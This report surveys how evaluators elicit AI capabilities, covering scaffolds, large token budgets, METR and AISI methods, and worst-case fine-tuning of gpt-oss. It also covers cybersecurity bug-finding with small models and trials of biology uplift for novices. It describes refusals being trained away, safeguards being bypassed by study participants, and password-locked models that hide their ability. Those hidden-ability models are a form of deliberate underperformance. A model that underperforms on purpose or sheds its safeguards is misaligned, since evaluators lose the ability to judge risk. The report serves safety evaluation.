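The scaffolds METR compared may still differ, because its test could easily have missed a modest improvement and equal averages can hide differences on individual tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds on 39 tasks that involve reproducing scientific results. Yet the outcome differed on 12 of the tasks, and every task was solvable with at least one of the scaffolds tested. Some of these differences were probably due to luck, since the same scaffold can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Still, someone who tries several scaffolds could solve more tasks than they would with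 any one of them.

The finding may not apply to every model either. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve small language models, reports almost identical scores for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code (17.1%) and in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold (17.3%). But Opus 4.5 was the only model for which OpenCode matched the developer's own scaffold.

### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

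If better models could do everything a scaffold does, the effect of scaffolds would fade over time. On software tasks, it seems to have shrunk. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o in different scaffolds, 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The range could have narrowed partly because high scores leave less room for improvement. Comparing the odds of success allows for this, and the effect still shrank, at least among the few scaffolds tried with the newer models. The odds were about 2.3 times higher with the best scaffold than the worst for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 1.3 times higher for the Opus models.

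Brilliantov and colleagues found a similar pattern. The simple session did at least as well as every elaborate scaffold with the strongest models, but one elaborate scaffold had a slightly higher average with the smaller Gemma 4 31B. They think developers now train models to do things that scaffolds used to do, such as testing a program and deciding what to try next.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results support this only for the easier questions. With the affected runs removed, the gaps on those questions shrank as model ability increased, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, they were 26, 22 and 28. One possible explanation is that Opus could answer the easier questions with any scaffold, while a good scaffold could still help it with the harder ones. As a model improves, it may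 therefore need less help with today's tasks but begin to benefit from help with tasks that were previously out of reach.

Some help from scaffolds is also hard to replace for a theoretical reason. A neural network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it writes anything. A bigger maze, for example, takes more steps to solve. A scaffold can provide the extra steps by calling the model repeatedly and recording which parts of the maze have been explored.

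*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model that reasons only briefly can't match a scaffold that carries out a search, assuming NL ⊄ TC⁰ (roughly, that some path-finding problems need more steps in sequence than a fixed number of layers can provide). In the paper's experiments, models trained to imitate a scaffolded system of the same size never matched it. Larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap.

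Longer reasoning can replace some of what a scaffold does, so part of a scaffold's apparent benefit may come from extra inference compute. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. In each setup, scaffolds with higher average scores also had higher average costs. The extra compute may have produced the better scores, but success can also raise the cost, because an agent that reaches a new level keeps playing after others have stopped.

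### When a stronger model writes the scaffold

People wrote most of the scaffolds described so far, but models can write them too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked stronger models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks came from four benchmarks of "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what other people know and want. In a typical question, Anna might put a ball in a box and leave the room, after which Ben moves the ball to a drawer. The model must then predict where Anna will look for it.

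Each builder model received 195 questions with answers and could write any program as a scaffold to help GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers tested each scaffold on 3,900 other questions. On average across the four benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.49 by itself and 0.91 with the best scaffold, which GPT-5.5 wrote. The average over all 57 scaffolds was 0.76. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 without a scaffold.

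In the best run, ordinary code answered 86% of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini, so these results don't clearly show a weak model overtaking a stronger one with no change to its weights. The builder model had solved the general problem in advance and saved the solution as a program. For a question like the one about Anna, the program only has to record where each character last saw the object. In another run, code answered every question and scored 0.88, so removing GPT-5.4-mini would not have changed the result.

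The model contributed more in some other runs. With one scaffold that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, code answered only 46% of the questions, yet the score was 0.87. GPT-5.4-mini had to answer the rest, though the scaffold helped by presenting them more simply and specifying the form of the answer. Scores tended to be higher when code answered more of the questions, but Qian and colleagues did not test each scaffold with a model that guesses at random, which would best separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

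How much a scaffold helped also depended on the model using it. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.76 by itself and averaged 0.87 with scaffolds, but the scaffold lowered its score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, usually where it was already doing well. Even GPT-5.4-mini could write a useful scaffold for itself, with an average score of 0.68, although agents that rewrite their own scaffolds fit better under self-improvement. A scaffold that researchers had designed for this kind of question scored 0.94, higher than any of the automatic ones.

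For dangerous capabilities, where an answer comes from matters less than whether the whole system can produce it. A strong model's solution can be saved as code that anyone can copy and run alongside a weak model, without the strong model's safeguards. But the code in this study worked because the benchmarks repeat a few patterns. It contributed least on the benchmark with free-flowing dialogue, and the study didn't include anything like breaking into an unfamiliar network.

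### Operating scientific software

Scientific software can give a model abilities that took experts decades to build. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) describes a system in which general language models operate Rosetta, a suite of programs for modelling proteins and other large molecules. The models choose what to run, study the results and correct their approach when something fails.

The system performed as well as leading AI models built specially for protein design when designing proteins from the standard amino acids, the building blocks that living things normally use. It also beat baselines set by human experts on designs that include non-standard amino acids. Specialised AI models can't currently do those tasks because there is too little data to train them on.

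Most of the detailed knowledge of how molecules behave comes from Rosetta, not from the language model's weights. The language model decides how to use Rosetta, which previously required a trained person. The study predicts similar results with other software only if the model was trained on related scientific literature and the software has a well-organised interface. A model without that training could run the same programs but might choose the wrong ones or fail to recognise a bad result.

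## How do evaluators find out what a model can do?

Evaluators have to decide which tools and scaffold to give a model, and how many tokens and attempts to allow it. A poor choice can make a capable model look harmless. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it would reach with better elicitation. Nobody knows the best a model could do, so evaluators can't measure the whole gap. They can only show that it was at least a certain size, by finding a method that gets a higher score.

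Underestimating a model matters most when a company or government has decided in advance what level of ability would call for stronger safeguards, because the model can pass that level without anyone noticing. One aim of AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is to make claims about such thresholds more reliable.

### METR's procedure

In March 2024 METR published guidelines that break elicitation into steps. It called the guidelines informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them. The aim is to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of it.

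METR had several reasons for not testing the model only as supplied. Someone who steals a model can fine-tune it, and if a company sells access to it widely, many users will try different prompts and tools. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

The evaluator first gives the model basic fine-tuning, so that it follows instructions and uses tools properly, and the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in steps, use a command line and handle tasks too long to fit in its input. The evaluator then runs the model on practice tasks, works out what causes most of the failures, fixes what can be fixed and repeats. This continues until the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure, or has dealt with the five biggest and new ones keep appearing. Finally, the model attempts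 a separate set of test tasks, which shows whether the improvements carry over to problems that weren't used for tuning.

The main difficulty is deciding which failures to count. Suppose a model is asked to repair a broken web server. If it refuses because the request sounds like hacking, or waits for a human to approve a command when nobody is there, METR calls the failure spurious. A little fine-tuning or an extra line of instructions would fix the problem on this task and almost any other. The evaluator may correct it during the test and let the model continue, or even count the attempt as a success. But if the model misunderstands a technical point about the server, the failure is real. The evaluator should try to fix such failures on the practice tasks, but has to accept any that appear in the test.

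Some failures are harder to classify because fixing them can cause other problems. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might cause careless mistakes on others. METR lets evaluators either correct such failures during the test or treat them as real after making a reasonable attempt to fix them.

Counting a refusal as a success errs on the safe side, because a criminal with the model's weights would first remove the refusals. But it may overstate what the model can do, since a model that refused might have failed anyway. Evaluators get better evidence by stopping the model from refusing and running the task again.

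METR also suggests ways to check the evaluator's work. An outsider can read the records of failed attempts and judge whether the evaluator classified them properly. A low success rate on easy tasks is a sign of poor elicitation. The most demanding check uses a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to act less capable than it is unless its input contains a password. If the elicitation procedure works, the model should get the same score with and without the password. METR does not require this check.

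At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. The margin allows for gains that other people might make after the test. For example, a company might decide that a model needs stronger security once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If the company expects better tools and scaffolds to add 15 percentage points before the next test, it should strengthen security when the model scores 35%.

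### METR's attempt to measure the margin

METR improved GPT-4 in stages to find out how large such gains might be. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions using the web. With the same simple scaffold, the pre-trained model succeeded 5% of the time, and the post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time.

METR then made its own improvements, adding tools for browsing, editing files and interpreting images. It also trained a copy of GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but with a margin of about 6 points on each figure, the increase was not statistically significant.

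METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, other people can't easily make it dramatically more capable. The evidence was limited because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, left many known techniques untried, and used few tasks related to dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to improve. METR may also have overestimated the gain from OpenAI's post-training, because it spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the raw model.

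The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. METR allowed its agents 500,000 tokens for each task, and they had stopped improving by that point. Recent models can keep making progress on hacking tasks with a hundred times as many tokens.

### What larger budgets bring out

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. Until late 2025, giving a model a much larger token budget had rarely changed the result, because models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from mistakes. Newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. These runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so people outside government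 could afford this level of performance too.

Researchers at AISI then looked at whether the same was true outside hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. It also included AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

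The evaluators changed three things about the usual way of testing. They gave each attempt a much larger token budget. When the model's input passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary, so it could keep working for far longer than its input limit would normally allow. The model could also submit up to 999 answers instead of one, although the attempt ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. The scaffold was otherwise a plain ReAct loop, with no features designed for any particular benchmark.

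The table shows how much the models' scores rose on average when the budget increased from the largest that published tests typically use to the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tried | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
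| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The uncertainty around the two large gains is almost as big as the gains themselves, so the gains are a poor guide to how much any one model would improve. The FrontierMath result also comes from only twelve problems, each worth more than 8 points.

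The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already give models millions of tokens for this work, so the comparison starts from a high budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which covers the same research, starts from a lower one and reports that increasing the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet the models gained almost nothing from a larger one. Perhaps thinking for longer can't supply medical facts that a model doesn't know. McFadyen and colleagues say that the scaffold or the automatic grading could also be responsible.

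On hacking, the researchers could not find the limit. To judge whether a model was still improving, they compared its score *y* at the largest budget with its score at half that budget:

rate of improvement = [*y*(full budget) − *y*(half budget)] / log₁₀ 2

This gives how many points a tenfold increase in tokens would add if the model kept improving at the same rate. A model that solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million is improving at about 10 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues counted anything below 1 point as levelling off. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles with a limit of 50 million tokens, all ten models were still improving faster than that, so every score was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

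On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it could get no further, and so had Mythos Preview, which was already completing most of the attack. An earlier AISI study of seven models, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found no levelling off. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget was multiplied by the same factor, so each further improvement takes as many extra tokens as several earlier ones combined.

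### Who can tell which answer is right?

These scores come from a generous rule that gave a model credit for a task if any of its answers was correct, even if it later changed that answer. Counting only the first or last answer in the tests without feedback lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

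In half the attempts, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. This made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing more than one answer raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and by 9.3 points without it. For many expert questions, nobody could give such feedback, because someone who could check the answer wouldn't need the model. In hacking, the target's response often shows whether an attempt worked, so high scores from repeated attempts are more realistic there than for designing a biological weapon.

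An evaluator can also divide a budget among several fresh attempts instead of spending it all on one. If each of *k* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose one long attempt succeeds 60% of the time. Ten attempts with a tenth of the token budget each would do better if each succeeded 12% of the time, because the chance of at least one success would be 72%. But if each succeeded only 5% of the time, that chance would be 40%. Dividing the budget helps only if each attempt still has enough tokens to make progress on the task.

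In the AISI study, dividing the largest budget among ten attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. It also helped a lot on HealthBench, where longer attempts had not. A model that gains nothing from one kind of extra computing may still gain from another, and someone with a strong motive would try both.

### Why small budgets hide more of a newer model's ability

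Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time that skilled people need for 289 hacking and software tasks with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. The number of tokens rose roughly in line with

(human time)ᵇ, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0

so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

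Suppose an older model can solve tasks that take an expert up to one hour, and a newer one can solve tasks that take up to ten. If the one-hour tasks need 2 million tokens and the ten-hour tasks need 20 million, a test with a limit of 2.5 million will give both models the same score. Raising the limit to 50 million won't change the older model's score, because it can't solve the longer tasks, but it will reveal most of what the newer model can do.

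AISI's results show the same pattern, though real models don't divide so neatly. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete hacking tasks about 40 minutes long 80% of the time, and with 50 million it could complete tasks about 4 hours long at the same rate. For the best models, the length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

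The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI estimates a trend about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. The 14-hour estimate needs some caution, though. AISI notes elsewhere that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the estimate extrapolates beyond anything the models attempted.

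McFadyen and colleagues traced most of the improvement between generations to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Newer models also used fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks, which partly counteracts the effect of a small budget, since a more efficient model needs fewer tokens for the same task. They gained less than older models from splitting the budget across separate attempts and, on some benchmarks, from submitting repeated answers. A small budget mostly hides newer models' ability to keep working on one long problem. The evidence for this is strongest in hacking, and METR's results suggest that it may not hold for all software work.

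### Fine-tuning as an attacker would

Larger budgets don't change a model's weights, but an attacker who has the weights can change them too. OpenAI tried to find out how much this would add to the capabilities of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

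The evaluators first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, with no loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialised material, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find errors inserted by another model.

The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than human experts. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did slightly better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested the two models independently and found that they performed about equally well.

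The model improved less at hacking than at biology. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on harder ones rose so little that chance could explain the difference. In simulated networks, it never succeeded without hints. Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding a browser, and neither helped with hacking. The original model had not refused any of the hacking tests, and browsing gave useful information in only 4% of attempts. The model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or abandoned promising ideas, and it had already been trained extensively in such general skills.

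More attempts would have raised the model's success rate, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many tries would be practical only where an attacker can keep failing unnoticed.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level of risk, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The limits of the testing matter because the conclusion supported a release that OpenAI wanted to make. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and used simple scaffolds. They did not try further pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, though a comparison with a model trained on more biology suggested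 this would bring no quick gains.

The experiment shows that elicitation can reach a limit. The researchers used some of the best training methods in the industry and still could not make gpt-oss much better at hacking. But they tested only one model, from 2025, which could not have made much use of the budgets that recent models benefit from.

### Does elicitation reveal an ability or add one?

When OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals, they revealed knowledge that the model already had. A scaffold that contains a file of correct answers adds something the model lacked. Most elicitation falls between these cases, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it reveals a capability or adds one. If a short period of fine-tuning brings out a skill, pre-training arguably supplied most of it, since nobody could teach it from nothing so quickly. But the fine-tuned model has different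 weights, so it is arguably a different model, and the test measures only what people could make out of the original.

The disagreement is partly about words, but several tests can show how much of a result comes from the model.

The cost of a technique is one clue to whether the model already had the ability it shows. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos count a technique as an enhancement only if it costs at most 10% as much as the original training and makes each use at most 100 times more expensive. They call these limits very arbitrary. A low cost suggests that the model already had most of what it needed, but doesn't prove it, because copying an answer key into a scaffold costs almost nothing even though the answers come from outside the model.

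Evaluators therefore also have reason to check whether the scaffold added to a model already contains the answer. They can replace the model with a much weaker one, or with random guesses, and run the scaffold again. If the score barely changes, the ability lies in the scaffold. This would probably happen with the scaffold that GPT-5.5 wrote for theory-of-mind questions, since ordinary code answered most of them.

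Evaluators can also check for memorisation by testing the model on problems it has never seen. If fine-tuning has taught it a skill, it should do better on these too, whereas memorised solutions will help only with the original problems. METR advises evaluators to look for specific signs of memorisation, such as long passages copied from a known solution, or a high score from a model whose reasoning shows little understanding. If an unexpectedly high score were enough by itself, evaluators could dismiss any worrying result as memorisation.

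Finally, an evaluator can try the same enhancement on a weaker model. If the enhancement works only with the stronger model, it must depend on something in that model's weights. Lifland and colleagues think it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2, a 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming without training a new model.

By these standards, a larger token budget clearly reveals ability, because the extra tokens contain no information about the task. Telling a model whether its answers are correct does add information. McFadyen and colleagues therefore left out multiple-choice questions, which a model could have answered by guessing until it was right. A web browser is a mixed case, because it supplies facts but the model has to find and understand the right ones.

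What evaluators should do depends on whether elicitation revealed an ability or added it. If the model already had the ability when it was tested, a better test would have found it. If the ability depends on a tool invented a year later, the original test may have been good, and the only remedy is to test again.

### Forecasting gains after the test

In March 2024, as part of risk assessments by the organisation SaferAI, Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate how much a model would gain from later enhancements. They started from the techniques that Davidson and colleagues had reviewed and expressed each gain as an equivalent increase in training compute. They then had to guess how well the techniques combine. Multiplying the gains together would overestimate the total, because two techniques may solve the same problem.

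They grouped the techniques into five kinds, ranked the combined gain of each kind from largest (*C*₀) to smallest (*C*₄), and gave each one less weight than the one before:

total gain = *C*₀ × *C*₁^0.6 × *C*₂^0.36 × *C*₃^0.216 × *C*₄^0.1296

If one kind were worth 100 times the training compute, another 10 times, and the rest added nothing, the total would be about 400 times instead of 1,000. The 0.6 was a guess, and each later power is 0.6 times the previous one.

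On this basis, enhancements had been adding the equivalent of about ten times more training compute each year. Other plausible guesses about how techniques combine gave estimates from 4 to 40 times. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best, and part of the increase came from people spending more on each use of a model. But the estimate leaves out techniques whose effects nobody had measured. Gains on any one model would also eventually slow, as the example of GPT-2 suggests.

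The forecast is too uncertain to set a precise safety margin, but it is a good reason to have one. Davidson and colleagues had already recommended a "safety buffer", in which developers restrict a model that isn't yet dangerous if they expect later improvements to make it so. Lifland and colleagues came to think that future work should measure dangerous abilities directly and rely less on equivalent training compute. AISI's budget curves are closer to direct measurement, and AISI is now trying to predict performance at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets.

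Later gains also make training compute a less reliable basis for rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safety measures, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Suppose a developer used half that, 5 × 10²⁴. If new tools and scaffolds then improved the model's hacking as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, it would hack as well as a model trained with five times the threshold, but its training compute would still be below the threshold.

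Such a threshold is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, because a regulator can apply it before anyone has tested a model. It is much less useful as evidence that a model below it is safe.

### What companies and the EU now require

Many leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies features that recur in these frameworks, including a timetable for testing and an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities (elicitation). The details vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of its criteria concern elicitation and retesting.

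| What the framework should contain | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation thorough enough to match likely attackers | OpenAI 90%; Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| A commitment to test at set intervals | Anthropic 100%; Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or less |
| An account of how later enhancements affect the results | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or less |

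Anthropic had based its retesting schedule on both elapsed time and increases in computing. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Microsoft promised to retest its models at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. These scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Companies also revise their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

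California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law could discourage companies from making precise commitments about retesting, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

The EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act, is more specific about elicitation. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, explains that companies agree under the Code to use at least state-of-the-art methods. These should minimise the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it, and should match what likely attackers could do and how people will normally use the model. Examples include fine-tuning the model and changing its prompts, tools, scaffold and inference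 compute. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) must send regulators a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, keep the report up to date, and monitor the model once it is in use. This is a sensible response to capability gains that come after testing, provided that companies reassess a model when scaffolds get much better or tokens get much cheaper.

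"State-of-the-art" is a demanding standard for elicitation because the methods keep changing. A budget of 500,000 tokens was generous for METR's agents in 2024, but a test with that budget would now miss much of what the best models can do. Regulators often can't tell whether a budget was large enough, because many developers and evaluators don't publish it. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources of test results gave no token limit. Without knowing the limit, a reader can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or only that it ran out of tokens.

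## What do people contribute?

A model with good tools and plenty of tokens may still fail at a task that it could complete with a person's help. People can direct the system by choosing its targets and checking its work, carry out physical steps that software can't, and give it access to accounts, money and equipment. They can also act on its advice, which lets a system without such access affect the world through their decisions.

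What people contribute can make a limited model part of a dangerous system. A model that can't tell which part of a program is worth attacking is still useful to a hacker who can. People can also contribute without intending harm. Someone who connects an assistant to an email account or follows its investment advice may have no idea that anything is wrong.

### Directing the system

Within days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, AISLE tried much cheaper models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE runs its own AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, so it had an interest in the result. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort explains that the testers first picked out the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. They told eight small or inexpensive models that the function handled data arriving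 over a network and asked each to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion weights at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The models did much worse on a subtler flaw, the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug that Mythos Preview had found. One model explained it fully and another partly. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

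A follow-up test also made the FreeBSD result less impressive. AISLE ran six of the models three times each on the flawed function and on the repaired version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired one. If one function in 1,000 had a serious flaw, a model that flagged every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would raise about 667 alarms per 1,000 functions, and only one would be real. The models might make fewer mistakes on ordinary code, because the repaired function was almost identical to the flawed one, but somebody would still have to sort through the alarms.

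Critics replied that recognising a flaw is different from finding it. A comment on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real job is finding the needle in a haystack. Fort acknowledges that the experiments did not test discovery across a whole codebase, but argues that a good scaffold can narrow the search before the model analyses the code.

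AISLE then built such a scaffold. According to AISLE's *System Over Model*, it repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw without anyone selecting the code by hand, using models as small as the smallest in the first test. It also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This answers the critics well on the easier flaw. It also means that people don't have to supply direction each time, because AISLE's experts put their knowledge of how to search into a program, which the company released for anyone to use.

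Writing a working attack is harder. Fort told the models which defences FreeBSD lacked and asked how they would exploit the flaw. They produced plausible plans, but nobody ran them, and none included the method Mythos Preview had used to get around the main obstacle.

The best models need direction too. In May 2026 Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* gathered accounts from companies that had early access to Mythos Preview and to a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for security work. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 bugs with the models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30% of the models' reports were false alarms, but this share fell once the company adapted the models to the software they were searching. XBOW, which makes AI for security testing, found Mythos Preview extremely good at reading source code but less good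 at confirming that an attack would work.

Cisco was harsher, and wrote that models make confident but wrong claims so often that their unreviewed output is worthless. It got better results by having the models put each claim in a form they could check, and then check it, than by telling them to be more careful.

All these companies were defending software, and defenders have to review every report. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can discard the other reports after trying them. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, told Axios that attackers won't have the same learning curve, because they are already experts at exploiting software. The need for skilled direction therefore protects better against novices than against professional hackers.

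### Carrying out physical steps

Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, so a model that only produces text needs someone to do that work. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But nobody knew whether such a model could help a novice with laboratory work. Researchers test this by comparing novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet, and they call the difference uplift.

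Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). The table also includes two small laboratory trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

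| Trial | People | Kind of work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Leaned towards AI, but too small to tell |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% without AI (ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate as without AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

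Hong and colleagues had volunteers, mostly undergraduates, work alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

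The trial had too few successes to estimate AI's effect precisely. The interval includes both AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it was without AI and AI raising it more than two and a half times. If AI had doubled the rate to about 13%, a trial of this size would more likely than not have missed it.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On a basic cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing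 how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

The computer-based study found much larger uplift with models from the same period. On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did even better by themselves, so many people would have done better on these problems by copying the model's answer. Safeguards did little to stop participants, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

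This study was less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only the 47 people with technical backgrounds, who did the coding tasks. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI. A few participants also found some of the test questions online.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is probably because laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation.

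But the models also often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. They also report that models from 2026 are more accurate, so the trial's result may understate what current models would add. Only a new trial could show by how much, because a novice can still fail even with perfect instructions.

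Some trials have also found uplift in written planning, which needs no laboratory. Anthropic reported that people in its 2025 trial scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

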